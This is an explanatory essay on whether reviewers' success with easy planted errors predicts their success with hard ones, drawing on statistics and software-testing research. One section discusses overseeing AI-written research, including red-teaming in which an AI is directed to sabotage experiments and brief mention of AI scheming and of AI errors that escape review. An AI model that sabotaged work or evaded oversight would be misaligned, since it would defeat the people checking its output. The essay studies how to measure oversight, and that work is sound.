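# Do detection rates on easy planted errors predict detection rates on hard ones?

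## What is a planted-error audit, and what is it meant to predict?

A planted-error audit measures how well somebody finds mistakes. An organiser deliberately puts errors into some material, records where they are, gives the material to whoever normally checks it, and counts how many of the errors the checker flags. Software engineers use the method on their test suites, airports on their baggage screeners, and forensic laboratories on their examiners. The method is useful because the organiser knows where all the planted errors are, whereas records of ordinary mistakes leave out any that no check caught.

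Suppose a research organisation reviews 500 reports a year. An auditor picks 50 of them and, without the reviewers' knowledge, puts one simple flaw into each, such as a percentage calculated from the wrong total or a chart with two labels swapped. The reviewers catch 45 of the 50 flaws, or 90%. But the organisation mainly wants to know how often reviewers catch flaws that nobody planted, such as a badly controlled experiment or a bug in an analysis script that nudges every result in the same direction. Does the 90% rate on planted flaws help predict that?

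Catching 45 of 50 planted errors is fairly direct evidence of how often the reviewers catch swapped labels and wrong totals. For similar errors in similar reports, their true detection rate probably lies between 79% and 96% (a 95% confidence interval). But this interval accounts only for sampling error, not for the difference between detecting a swapped label and detecting a badly controlled experiment. Planting 5,000 swapped labels would give a more precise detection rate for swapped labels, but it would not show how often the reviewers catch badly controlled experiments.

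### Catch rates and difficulty

A planted error (programmers often say "seeded" or "injected") is one that someone inserts on purpose, recording its location. A natural error is one that arises in the ordinary course of the work. The detector is the person, team, tool, test suite or AI model that does the checking. Its catch rate is the share of errors it finds, and its false alarm rate is the share of correct items it flags.

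The catch rate should be read alongside the false alarm rate, since anyone can catch 100% of planted errors by rejecting every report. Suppose the reviewers who caught 45 of the 50 planted flaws also flagged 405 of the 450 reports that the auditor left alone. Their 90% catch rate is then worthless, because they flag 90% of reports whether or not a flaw was planted. If they flagged only nine of the 450, the same catch rate is impressive. Some of those nine flags may be correct, however, because the untouched reports may contain natural errors, and somebody has to check them by hand to find out. The auditor therefore gets an exact count of planted errors caught, but a false alarm rate that depends on further checking.

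An error is easy if most detectors of the relevant kind catch it, and hard if most of them miss it. Difficulty therefore depends on the population of detectors. A short script finds duplicated rows in a dataset within a second, while a person reading the finished report has almost no chance of noticing them. Simple errors can also be hard. Changing a minus sign to a plus takes one keystroke, but the result can be very hard to find on page forty of a derivation. Auditors like simple errors because they are quick to make and indisputably wrong, but auditors still have to measure whether reviewers find them easy.

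An error can also become easier or harder to find when the people looking for it change their habits. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam on relying on AI models at work: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". If a team stops reading code, a bug that shows only in the code may go from easy to hard to find.

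### The difficulty gap and the origin gap

The errors an organisation worries about can differ from planted errors in difficulty and origin. The difficulty gap is how much harder they are than planted errors for a given population of detectors to find. The origin gap is the difference in kind between an error that somebody inserted and one that arose during the work, and it can remain even when the two are equally hard to find.

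Suppose 60% of reviewers catch each of two flaws. In one report, an auditor has changed the sample size in the methods section from 480 to 840, so it no longer matches the tables. In another, the author misunderstood how a survey recorded refusals, and her methods, code, tables and conclusion all rest on that misunderstanding and agree with one another. A reviewer who compares numbers across sections will find the altered sample size but miss the misunderstanding. One who has worked with the survey before may well do the reverse. The detection rates match, but different reviewers catch each flaw. If the organisation trained everyone to compare numbers across sections, the detection rate for the altered sample size would rise towards 100%, while the rate for the misunderstanding would stay about the same.

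Most studies vary difficulty and origin at once, comparing easy planted errors with hard natural ones. If the teams that do well on the planted set do no better than others on the natural set, researchers can't tell whether difficulty or origin is the reason. They would also need to test hard planted errors or easy natural ones. Hard planted errors take a lot of work to produce because somebody skilled has to design each one. Researchers can only collect natural errors that somebody eventually found, so the hardest ones are missing from the sample.

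Errors made by AI systems may widen both gaps. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the possibility that these errors will differ from human mistakes and will concentrate where reviewers are least likely to catch them.

### Four conclusions people draw from the result

People might use a catch rate on easy planted errors in four ways, which require different amounts of evidence. The figures in this table are invented, for four imaginary review teams.

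| Team | Catch rate on easy planted errors | Catch rate on hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 15% |
| B | 90% | 60% |
| C | 40% | 10% |
| D | 35% | 70% |

Level prediction means inferring the hard catch rate from the easy one. It gives the wrong rate for every team here, which can lead a manager to underestimate how many errors a team missed. Suppose Team B finds 18 hard errors in a year's reports. A manager who assumes a 90% catch rate will conclude that there were 20 such errors and that the team missed 2. At the team's actual rate of 60%, there were 30 and the team missed 12.

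Rank prediction requires only that the better team on easy errors also be better on hard ones. Team B beats Team C on both, so a manager who compared their results on easy errors would choose correctly, despite being quite wrong about their detection rates on hard ones. But the same manager would pick Team A over Team B, even though A catches a quarter as many hard errors.

Failure inference means inferring a poor catch rate on hard errors from a poor catch rate on easy ones. It holds for Team C but not for Team D, which could plausibly be a group of senior specialists who never check the arithmetic and go straight to the experimental design. Reassurance inference means inferring a good catch rate on hard errors from a good catch rate on easy ones. It holds for Team B (if 60% counts as good) but fails badly for Team A, whose members might be meticulous checkers with no training in the field.

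Failure inference and reassurance inference are converses, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other, though the two are easily confused. Failure inference is the claim that whoever can catch hard errors can also catch easy ones, which is plausible for most kinds of work. Reassurance inference is the claim that whoever can catch easy errors can also catch hard ones. Few people would accept this second claim if it were stated outright, but many organisations act on it when they report a good audit score.

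Failing an easy audit can be much stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose half of all teams are good at hard errors, and that 95% of those teams pass an easy audit, as do 80% of the rest. Passing then raises the chance that a team is good at hard errors from 50% to 54%, while failing lowers it to 20%. These numbers are made up, but something similar happens with any audit that nearly all good teams and most poor teams pass. The size of the difference in a real audit depends on how skill at easy errors is related to skill at hard errors across detectors.

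### The proposal to test AI safety researchers

AI companies now have a practical reason to care about how well reviewers catch errors. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also estimates that, as of August 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. That person can approve the work without understanding it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They say it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI escape human review, which means that, in audit terms, the catch rate on natural errors is unknown.

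One way to measure it is to wait for defects to surface and then look back at who reviewed them. Chan and colleagues propose such retrospectives, which would track how many defects there were, how severe they were, and how long they took to surface. The errors are natural rather than planted, so there is no origin gap. But the results come late, and defects that nobody notices are never counted. Chan and colleagues also rate retrospectives as the most laborious of the oversight measures they recommend to companies. They also propose oversight red-teaming, which is closer to a planted-error audit. A company directs an AI system to subvert its research, for instance by sabotaging experiments, and checks whether the oversight it uses in production would detect this. Bodkin and colleagues read this as mainly a test of automated safeguards, with little bearing on whether the people involved understand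 the work.

Their own comprehension audits do not use planted errors. Independent auditors choose a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance, much as in a thesis defence. The auditors expect a thorough grasp of the design and of how the implementation behaves, but not an explanation of the root causes of a model's behaviour. If the team falls short, development of that piece stops until the team fixes the problem. This kind of audit can reveal poor understanding that a catch rate would miss, since a reviewer can spot a swapped label in a report she does not understand. But people can explain a design fluently and still overlook the line where the code departs from it, so a company still has to test its staff on errors to find out whether they catch them.

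Ariel Gil, a technical research manager at Pivotal Research, proposed doing that with AI safety researchers in an agenda drafted in mid-2025 and posted in 2026. The agenda concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and the prospect of handing much of that effort to AI systems. It started from a worry about this handover raised by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* attributes the worry to both Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and summarises it as "garbage-in, garbage-out". People want AI's help with making powerful AI safe because they do not know how to do it themselves. The worry is that if they train an AI on the task anyway, it will reproduce their bad ideas and they will be unable to tell.

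Gil calls this the discernment problem. In *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short account of the agenda, Gil argues that automated researchers of roughly human ability could fail people without deceiving them. The handover might seem fine at first, people would grow complacent, and the early successes might leave little margin for error if things then went wrong. Gil also thinks people are already not very good at catching errors in model output.

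Gil describes the experiment in an appendix to a governance paper on the same problem. Experimenters would give a group of AI safety researchers faulty research outputs, or a faulty model, without mentioning the faults, and record whether the researchers caught them. Gil reasons that if the researchers miss fairly simple flaws, nobody should expect them to find more complex ones easily. Gil adds that this would be true even if the AI were not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), and even before considering whether a safety technique that works now would also work on a superintelligent system.

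Gil's argument only supports drawing a conclusion when researchers fail the test. Gil does not claim that researchers who caught the simple flaws would also catch the complex ones, and nothing in the argument supports that. If a company's staff scored 90%, the argument would not justify treating the result as evidence that they could keep up with automated research.

Even a low score needs careful interpretation, because of teams like Team D. Alignment researchers who skim the numbers and concentrate on whether an argument makes sense could miss a batch of planted slips and still judge arguments well. A manager who relied on the score would then wrongly conclude that the team was incompetent. Presumably the remedy is to plant simple flaws in the arguments too, which takes more skill than swapping labels.

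Nobody has run the experiment. Gil has paused the project and thinks the current design mostly does not work, though a similar one might. The post mentions "various reasons" without listing them. One may be small numbers, as AI safety is not a large field. If 20 researchers each received one flawed output and ten caught the flaw, the true catch rate could lie between about 30% and 70%. Keeping participants blind would also be difficult, since people who agree to join a study of AI-written research are likely to look for faults. In the closest existing work that Gil knows of, several interpretability teams, who study the inner workings of models, examined a model that other researchers had tampered with.

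Gil also raises the possibility of skipping the experiment, assuming that human researchers are quite bad at detecting flaws in model outputs, and working on what to do about it. This makes some sense if a good score would reassure nobody, because it would then change nobody's plans, and people who already expect a poor score would learn little from getting one. The reason to run the test anyway is that other people do not expect a poor score. Some of them will decide how much research to hand over to AI, and they may find a measured catch rate of 50% harder to dismiss than somebody else's assumption.

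## What must be true for easy catches to predict hard ones?

A reviewer's catch rate on easy errors, such as swapped labels, can predict her catch rate on hard ones, such as badly controlled experiments, only if something connects the two. The simplest connection would be a general skill at finding errors, with hard errors requiring more of it than easy ones. Psychologists who design exams have long used this kind of model to compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. If the auditor knows how much harder the hard errors are, the model gives an exact rule for calculating a reviewer's catch rate on them from her catch rate on easy ones.

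### One skill and a known difficulty gap

The Rasch model takes its name from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. It assigns each detector one number for skill and each error one number for difficulty. The chance of a catch, p, depends only on the difference between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = skill − difficulty

The odds of a catch are p / (1 − p). A detector with a 95% chance of catching an error has odds of 19 to 1, and one with a 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is 0 at 50%, about 2.9 at 95% and about −2.9 at 5%. A detector whose skill equals an error's difficulty therefore catches it half the time.

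Suppose the difficulty gap between easy and hard errors is 3 on this scale. Every reviewer's log-odds of catching an error are then 3 lower for hard errors, which means their odds are divided by about 20. A reviewer who catches 95% of easy errors goes from odds of 19 to 1 to slightly worse than even, and catches 49% of hard ones. A reviewer who catches 98% of easy errors goes from 49 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1, and catches 71% of hard ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of easy errors catches only 7% of hard ones.

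The first two reviewers are three percentage points apart on easy errors and 22 apart on hard ones. And these figures all assume a gap of 3. With other gaps, the same easy catch rates imply very different hard ones:

| Catch rate on easy errors | Hard catch rate if the gap is 1 | If the gap is 3 | If the gap is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95% | 71% | 25% |
| 95% | 87% | 49% | 11% |
| 60% | 36% | 7% | 1% |

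A manager who knows only that her team caught 95% of the easy errors can't tell whether it catches most of the hard ones or about one in nine. To predict its detection rate on hard errors, she also needs to know how much detection drops from easy errors to hard ones, which she can't learn from the easy results alone.

Measuring the gap requires giving both kinds of error to the same detectors. If a panel of reviewers catches 95% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, the gap is about 3 in log-odds, and the manager can apply that figure to a team that has only taken the easy test. An organisation that has a set of hard errors could test everybody on them, but hard errors take a lot of work to make, and people talk about them afterwards. It might therefore make sense to use a small set on one panel and rely on easy errors for everyone else. The panel has to resemble the people the manager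 applies the gap to, and the gap must not change between the two tests.

The panel's results can also test the model, because if there is only one skill, every detector should show the same gap. In the earlier table of four imaginary teams, Team B caught 90% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones, so its odds fell from 9:1 to 1.5:1, a factor of six. Team C caught 40% and 10%, and its odds also fell by a factor of six. One skill and a gap of about 1.8 would fully account for both teams. But the same gap predicts that Team A, the meticulous checkers with no training in the field, would catch 76% of hard errors, and they caught 15%. It predicts that Team D, the specialists who ignore arithmetic, would catch 8%, and they caught 70%. No single gap fits all four teams, so a manager who had calibrated on B and C would be badly wrong about A and D.

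The other inferences need less than level prediction does. Rank prediction needs only that everybody's chance of a catch rises with the same skill, whatever the exact shape of the curve. Failure inference needs only that the hard catch rate is no higher than the easy one, so a team that catches 40% of easy errors catches at most 40% of hard ones. Reassurance inference is more demanding because it needs an upper limit on the gap between the two rates. Without that limit, a 95% score on easy errors doesn't guarantee any particular catch rate on hard ones.

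### Why high scores carry little information

Even with one skill and a known gap, an easy test may measure the skill too crudely to be useful. Suppose two reviewers have true catch rates of 95% and 98% on easy errors, and an auditor gives each of them 40. On average, the first will catch 38 and the second about 39. That difference is about 0.7 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the variation due to chance), so the auditor can't tell them apart. If the gap is 3 and the auditor gives each of them 40 hard errors instead, they will catch about 19 and 28 on average. This difference is about two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. The auditor would need to give each reviewer roughly 300 easy errors to separate them equally well.

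A planted error provides the most information about a reviewer's skill when she is as likely to catch it as to miss it. In the Rasch model, that information equals p(1 − p), where p is her chance of catching the error. It is 0.25 when the chance is even, about 0.05 at 95% and about 0.02 at 98%. If good and outstanding reviewers are both nearly certain to catch a swapped label, that error does little to distinguish them. Very hard errors have the same drawback, since an error with a 7% catch rate yields only about 0.07. To measure skill efficiently, an auditor should plant errors that about half the reviewers miss.

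The ceiling makes predictions about hard errors very imprecise. If a reviewer catches 38 of 40 easy errors, her true catch rate on them is probably between about 83% and 99%. Subtracting a gap of 3 gives a hard catch rate between 20% and 78%. If she catches all 40, her hard catch rate could still be as low as 34%. Both calculations assume that the auditor knows the gap exactly and that the one-skill model is true.

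Low scores don't have this problem. When a reviewer catches 24 of 40 easy errors, each error provides nearly the maximum information about their ability, so an easy test measures weak reviewers fairly precisely but strong ones poorly. It can identify reviewers who are struggling but can't rank the rest, who are usually the ones an organisation is considering for difficult work.

### When hard errors call for a different skill

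Someone with the patience and method to check that the numbers in a report agree may not know enough about experiments to notice that one lacks a proper control. A more realistic model therefore gives each detector one skill for easy errors and another for hard errors, and lets the two correlate across detectors. The correlation, r, is 1 if the two skills always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated.

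If easy and hard skill both follow a bell curve across the population, with correlation r between them, we can calculate how well one predicts the other. When easy skill is measured perfectly, the better of two randomly chosen detectors on easy errors has a 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π chance of also being better on hard ones. Knowing a detector's easy skill reduces the uncertainty about its hard skill, measured as a standard deviation, to √(1 − r²) of what it was before.

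| Correlation between the skills | Chance that the better detector on easy errors is better on hard ones | Uncertainty about hard skill that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 44% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 95% |
| 0 | 50% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 would count as substantial in most of psychology, but using it to predict which of two reviewers is better at hard errors gives the wrong answer one time in three, and it removes only 13% of the uncertainty about a reviewer's hard score. It is more useful for comparing groups. If a company chooses the top half of a large pool of reviewers by their easy scores, that group will be better at hard errors on average, even though many individuals in it won't be. The correlation would have to be very high to be a good basis for deciding whether a particular team can check a particular kind of research.

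These figures assume perfect measurement, but real test scores vary partly by chance, which makes the correlation between two sets of scores smaller than the correlation between the underlying skills. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the skills correlate at 0.8 and the tests have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.59. If a study finds a weak correlation between radiologists' detection rates on obvious and subtle cancers, the skills may differ, or nearly everyone may just have scored close to 100% on the obvious cases, which lowers that test's reliability.

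### When a low easy score misleads

If easy and hard errors require two different skills, failure on easy errors makes failure on hard ones likely but not certain. When the correlation between the skills (r) is 0.9, a detector one standard deviation below average on easy errors (worse than about 84% of detectors) has only a 2% chance of being above average on hard ones. When r is 0.5, the chance is 28%. A detector one standard deviation above average on easy errors has the same chances of being below average on hard ones. Passing and failing are therefore equally informative about relative standing in this model. Failure is more informative about the absolute detection rate only because hard errors are harder.

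A skilled reviewer can also score low because of lapses in attention. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of easy errors. The first reads everything carefully but isn't very skilled, so with a gap of 3 she catches 7% of the hard errors. The second would catch 98% of easy errors and 71% of hard ones when paying attention, but he pays attention to only about 61% of the material. He therefore catches about 43% of the hard errors, six times as many as the first reviewer. If his attention lapses only in the routine parts of a report, where planted errors tend to be, he might still catch 71% of the hard ones.

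Other reviewers skip trivial errors on purpose, as the specialists in Team D might, so their score on wrong totals reflects how they divide their time. The auditor could ask them to look for every kind of error, but then the audit wouldn't measure how they normally review.

Easy catches may also fail to predict hard ones because different processes catch the two kinds of error. Suppose a script recalculates every total before publication, and the reviewers know this and ignore totals. An auditor who plants wrong totals and collects the reviewers' comments before the script runs will find a catch rate near zero, even though the organisation catches nearly all such errors. This low rate would not show that the reviewers miss hard errors, because the auditor tested them on a job that the script does. If the script runs first, it will catch the planted totals, and the auditor could easily mistake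 the high catch rate for evidence that the reviewers judge experiments well.

An auditor can distinguish some of these cases by pointing the reviewer to the page with the error she missed. If she sees the error immediately, she probably lapsed or never looked. If she still can't see what is wrong, she lacks the knowledge and is much more likely to do poorly on harder errors of the same type.

### Catch rates also depend on willingness to flag

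A reviewer's catch rate depends on her skill, but she can also raise it by flagging more items, including ones she only half suspects. The models so far include only skill, while signal detection theory separates the two influences. In this theory, each item gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is, and she flags it if the impression exceeds her threshold. Sound items produce weak impressions on average, hard errors slightly stronger ones and easy errors much stronger ones, with random variation in each case. Her skill is the distance between the average impression from errors and the average from sound items, in units of that variation.

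Suppose two reviewers are equally skilled. For both, easy errors lie 3 units above sound items and hard errors lie 1 unit above. The cautious reviewer sets her threshold at 2, and the liberal one at 0.5.

| | Easy errors caught | Hard errors caught | Sound items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious reviewer | 84% | 16% | 2% |
| Liberal reviewer | 99% | 69% | 31% |

The liberal reviewer is no better than his colleague at distinguishing errors from sound work. He catches more errors, especially hard ones, because he accepts 13 times as many false alarms. Whether that is a good trade depends on how long a false alarm takes to resolve, and in research review it may take a week of somebody's time.

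To recover a reviewer's skill, the auditor needs both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The auditor converts each to a position on the bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. For easy errors, the cautious reviewer's 84% detection rate and 2% false alarm rate correspond to 1 and −2, a difference of 3. The liberal reviewer's 99% and 31% correspond to about 2.5 and −0.5, also a difference of 3.

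Differences in flagging threshold affect rank prediction as well as comparisons between two people. In a group of equally skilled reviewers, those who flag more freely will catch more easy errors and more hard ones. A researcher who correlates the two catch rates will find a strong relationship and may conclude that one skill explains both, when the shared factor is willingness to flag. An audit could also create such a relationship over time if a team that scored badly responded by flagging everything, which would raise its catch rates on both kinds of error without improving its judgement.

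### Mills's estimate of the errors that remain

Software engineers have used planted errors for a more ambitious purpose, which is to estimate how many natural errors a program still contains. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method, known as error seeding, in a 1972 technical report. A member of the test team plants a known number of errors and the others look for whatever they can find. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, gives the formula. If S is the number of planted errors, s the number of those that the testers find, and n the number of natural errors that they find, then the estimated total of natural errors is

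N = S × n / s

Suppose the testers find 90 of 100 planted errors and 45 natural ones. Mills's method assumes that they also caught 90% of the natural errors, which gives an estimate of 50 natural errors in total, with 5 left to find.

This is level prediction with an assumed gap of zero. Suppose instead that the program contained 40 easy natural errors and 30 hard ones, and the testers caught 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones. They would have found 36 easy errors and 9 hard ones, the same total of 45. But 25 of the 70 natural errors would remain, five times the estimate, and 21 of those would be hard, although hard errors were a minority at the start. Because the testers removed most of the easy errors, the errors they found are a poor guide to the ones that remain.

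The estimated total equals the true total times the catch rate on natural errors, divided by the catch rate on planted ones. Here that is 70 × 64% / 90%, or about 50. The estimate is correct only if the two catch rates are equal.

A related formula estimates how confident a tester can be that a program has no faults after finding every planted one. Pfleeger explains that a tester who plants 10 faults and finds all 10 without finding a natural one can be 10/11, or 91%, confident. With 49 planted faults, the figure rises to 98%, because a single natural fault that was just as easy to find would have only a 1 in 50 chance of being found last. The formula therefore assumes that natural and planted faults are equally easy to find, which Pfleeger notes "is not likely to be true". If the natural fault is much harder to find, it is very likely to be found last, so the tester should expect to find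 all 49 planted faults first. An organisation could plant 49 swapped labels, catch every one, and claim 98% confidence that its report was sound when the report still contained a harder error.

Researchers have disagreed since the method's early years about whether planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) reports the view of the software reliability researcher John Musa and his co-authors that planted defects are much easier to find, because people struggle to imitate natural ones. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* gives some evidence that the two are comparable. Researchers took 17 independently written Pascal programs that did the same job and produced 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured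 difficulty by how long a program ran on average before it failed. Both planted and natural errors ranged from easy to very hard to expose, and the two groups were roughly comparable overall. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, and occasionally a planted error corrected a natural one.

The experiment shows that people can plant errors that are hard to find, at least for a tester who runs the program and waits for it to fail. It doesn't show that auditors usually plant such errors, or that the same errors would be hard to find by reading the code. Difficulty varied within types, so auditors can't rely on matching type to match difficulty, for instance by planting one sign error for every sign error in last year's records. Pfleeger recommends such records as a guide to realistic planting but points out that projects that look similar may differ in unexpected ways.

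Planting errors with the same mix of difficulty as the real ones would solve the problem if anyone could do it. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, works through a program with 2,000 errors: 1,200 easy, 600 medium and 200 hard. Of these, 100 are planted, in the same proportions as the rest (60, 30 and 10). A debugger finds 480 easy errors, 100 medium ones and none of the hard ones. These 580 include 29 of the planted errors, so Mills's formula gives 580 × 100 / 29, which is exactly 2,000. The estimate includes all 200 hard errors because the debugger also missed the 10 hard planted ones, which lowered the share of planted errors she found and so raised the estimate. But to plant errors in the right proportions, the auditor had to know beforehand that a tenth of the errors were hard.

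### Estimating from the overlap between reviewers

Another method, capture-recapture, estimates the number of errors in a document without planting any. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many of the next catch carry marks. In reviewing, two people check the same document separately, and the errors the first one finds serve as the marked fish. If the second reviewer finds half of those errors, she has presumably found about half of all the errors. In an example from Pfleeger, one group finds 25 faults and another finds 30, with 15 in common. The estimated total is 25 × 30 / 15, or 50. The groups have found 40 between them, so an estimated 10 remain.

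Since all the errors are natural, there is no origin gap, but differences in difficulty cause the same problem as before. In the earlier example of 40 easy and 30 hard errors, if two reviewers independently catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, each finds 45. About 35 of these are found by both reviewers, nearly all of them easy, so the estimated total is 58. Together the reviewers have found 55, so about 3 errors seem to remain when the real number is 15. The search looks more complete than it is because both reviewers find mostly the same easy errors. According to *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, an estimate made under these conditions is an estimate of the easier subset.

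Differences between reviewers have the opposite effect. Suppose a document has 35 errors in its numbers and 35 in its reasoning, and two reviewers each specialise in a different kind, catching 30 of those and 5 of the other. They will have only about 9 errors in common, and the estimate will be around 143, double the true 70. The Air Force report describes such reviewers as "fishing in different waters". An estimate may be about right because the two effects happened to cancel.

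With more than two reviewers, statisticians can allow for some of this variation. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, describe four models. The simplest treats all errors and all inspectors alike, one lets only the errors vary, and another lets only the inspectors vary. The fullest lets both vary by multiplying a number for the inspector by a number for the error, but it still gives each inspector a single ability that applies to every error. Briand and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover inspectors who concentrate on particular types of defect, and the Rasch model has the same main weakness.

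### Link's result on errors that nobody finds

In general, adding reviewers and data is not enough to reveal how difficulty varies, and hence how many errors everybody missed. William Link, a statistician at the US Geological Survey, showed in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (2003) that reasonable models of how detectability varies can predict essentially the same observations from populations of very different sizes, so even very large samples can't show which model is right.

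*Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004), a later note by the same author, uses animal examples that apply directly to reviewers and errors. Six attempts at capture correspond to six reviewers reading the same material. In one version, the chance that a reviewer catches an error varies evenly across errors, from just under 1% to 76%. In the other, there are three groups of errors, with catch probabilities of about 16%, 45% and 69%. Both versions predict the same results for the errors that at least one reviewer finds: 23% are found by exactly one reviewer, another 23% by exactly two, and so on, falling to 3% found by all six. If the reviewers find 100 errors in total, they missed 22 under the first version and 15 under the second.

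The problem is worse with another pair of curves. With five reviewers, their predicted results agree to within about a tenth of a percentage point, so only an enormous sample could distinguish them. Yet if the reviewers find 100 errors, one curve implies that 83 remain and the other implies 156. Both curves are standard, and a statistician might choose either without much thought.

Results from six reviewers depend on the spread of catch probabilities only through six summary figures (the average probability, the average of its square, and so on up to the sixth power). An analyst who sees only the errors that somebody found can work out the ratios between these figures but not their overall scale, which is needed to calculate how many errors nobody found. In the extreme case, a document could contain another thousand errors that no reviewer has any chance of catching, and the reviewers' lists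 would be exactly the same. The same ambiguity exists in the six-reviewer example, where every error has at least a 5% chance of being found by at least one reviewer, so analysts can't remove it with their usual response that they only claim to estimate the detectable errors.

Other statisticians replied that the problem is less hopeless than this suggests. *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models* (Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini, 2006) gives conditions under which the data do determine the total, once the analyst has chosen a suitable family of curves. Link replied, according to Mao's *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes* (2008), that the ambiguity then arises between families. In *Identifiability of Population Size from Capture-Recapture Data with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities* (2009), Farcomeni and Tardella argue that the problem can be overcome with a different form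 of the likelihood, the function statisticians use to fit a model to data. Link's point seems more important for somebody managing reviewers, because she would have to choose a family before estimating anything, and her only evidence about the hardest errors is that nobody found them.

Planted errors partly avoid this problem, because the auditor knows how many of them nobody caught. If she plants errors at every level of difficulty, she can measure the catch rate at each one, including the hardest. She still doesn't know how many natural errors lie at each level, and Link's result implies that she can't generally work it out from the reviewers' lists.

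### How the estimates perform in software inspections

Software researchers have tested capture-recapture on documents with a known number of defects, and it worked better than the theory might suggest. Briand and colleagues used eight requirements documents that professional developers had inspected individually in experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Each document had between 15 and 29 known defects. The researchers formed every possible team of inspectors, estimated the number of defects from each team's results, and compared the estimate with the known number. The estimates were usually too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough to use. With four or five, the methods that allow defects to vary in difficulty typically came within 5% to 16% of the known total.

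The defects in these documents were real mistakes, some made when the documents were written and others discovered in later stages of development, so the researchers avoided the origin gap. But the "known number" leaves out any defect that nobody noticed. If the documents contained such defects, the estimates fell further short than the comparison suggests, and the defects missing from the known number would all be hard ones.

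Researchers have tried several corrections that sort errors by how many inspectors found them. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, split the errors into an easy class and a hard class and estimated each separately. Briand and colleagues report that the estimates improved but stayed too low when the classes were divided by whether more than 40% of inspectors had found an error, and were too high when errors found by only one inspector had their own class. Another method fits a curve to the number of inspectors who found each error, from the most obvious error to the least, and extends it to predict how many more errors there are. Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, developed a rule for choosing between this method and capture-recapture,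 and the rule avoided extreme misestimates on their data. Link's objection still applies to extending the curve, because doing so requires an assumption about how the hard errors continue the pattern of the easy ones.

The estimates may still be good enough for the simpler decision of whether to inspect a document again. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, simulated inspections under 48 sets of conditions, varying how hard the difficult defects were, how many there were, and how capable the inspectors were. The best method led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, studied natural defects in requirements documents from a university course. The estimates were too low after one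 inspection and too high after two, but were still useful for deciding whether to inspect again.

A very inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision about releasing a document, depending on how many remaining errors the organisation tolerates. If Mills's method gives an estimate of 5 remaining errors when there are really 25, a company that reinspects any document with more than 3 will make the right choice, but a company that tolerates up to 10 will wrongly release it.

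## Do tests that catch simple code changes also catch real faults?

Planting errors by hand is slow, but a computer can make thousands of small changes to a program and run the program's tests after each one. This method, called mutation testing, lets researchers run much larger experiments than they could with human reviewers. The detector is a test suite, a collection of checks that run the software on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Researchers also use mutation testing to compare fuzzers, tools that run a program on large numbers of random inputs. A suite's catch rate on planted errors is easy to measure, but researchers have argued for decades about whether it predicts the catch rate on natural errors, which they call real faults.

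### How mutation testing works

Suppose a museum charges 5 euros for children under 12 and 10 euros for everyone else. The program that sets the price might look like this:

```
if age < 12:
    price = 5
else:
    price = 10
```

The test suite has two tests, one checking that an 8-year-old pays 5 and the other that a 30-year-old pays 10. A mutation tool makes copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails on it.

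| Change | 8-year-old pays | 30-year-old pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `>` | 10 | 5 | Killed |
| `<` becomes `<=` | 5 | 10 | Survives |
| `5` becomes `0` | 0 | 10 | Killed |
| `10` becomes `0` | 5 | 0 | Killed |

The suite kills three of the four mutants, so its mutation score is 75%. The surviving mutant gives 12-year-olds the child's price, and neither test checks that age. A third test, checking that a 12-year-old pays 10, would kill this mutant and raise the score to 100%.

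Some mutants, called "equivalent" mutants, behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. For example, changing `age < 12` to `age <= 11` has no effect if all ages are whole numbers. No general procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, so a score below 100% may partly reflect changes that weren't errors.

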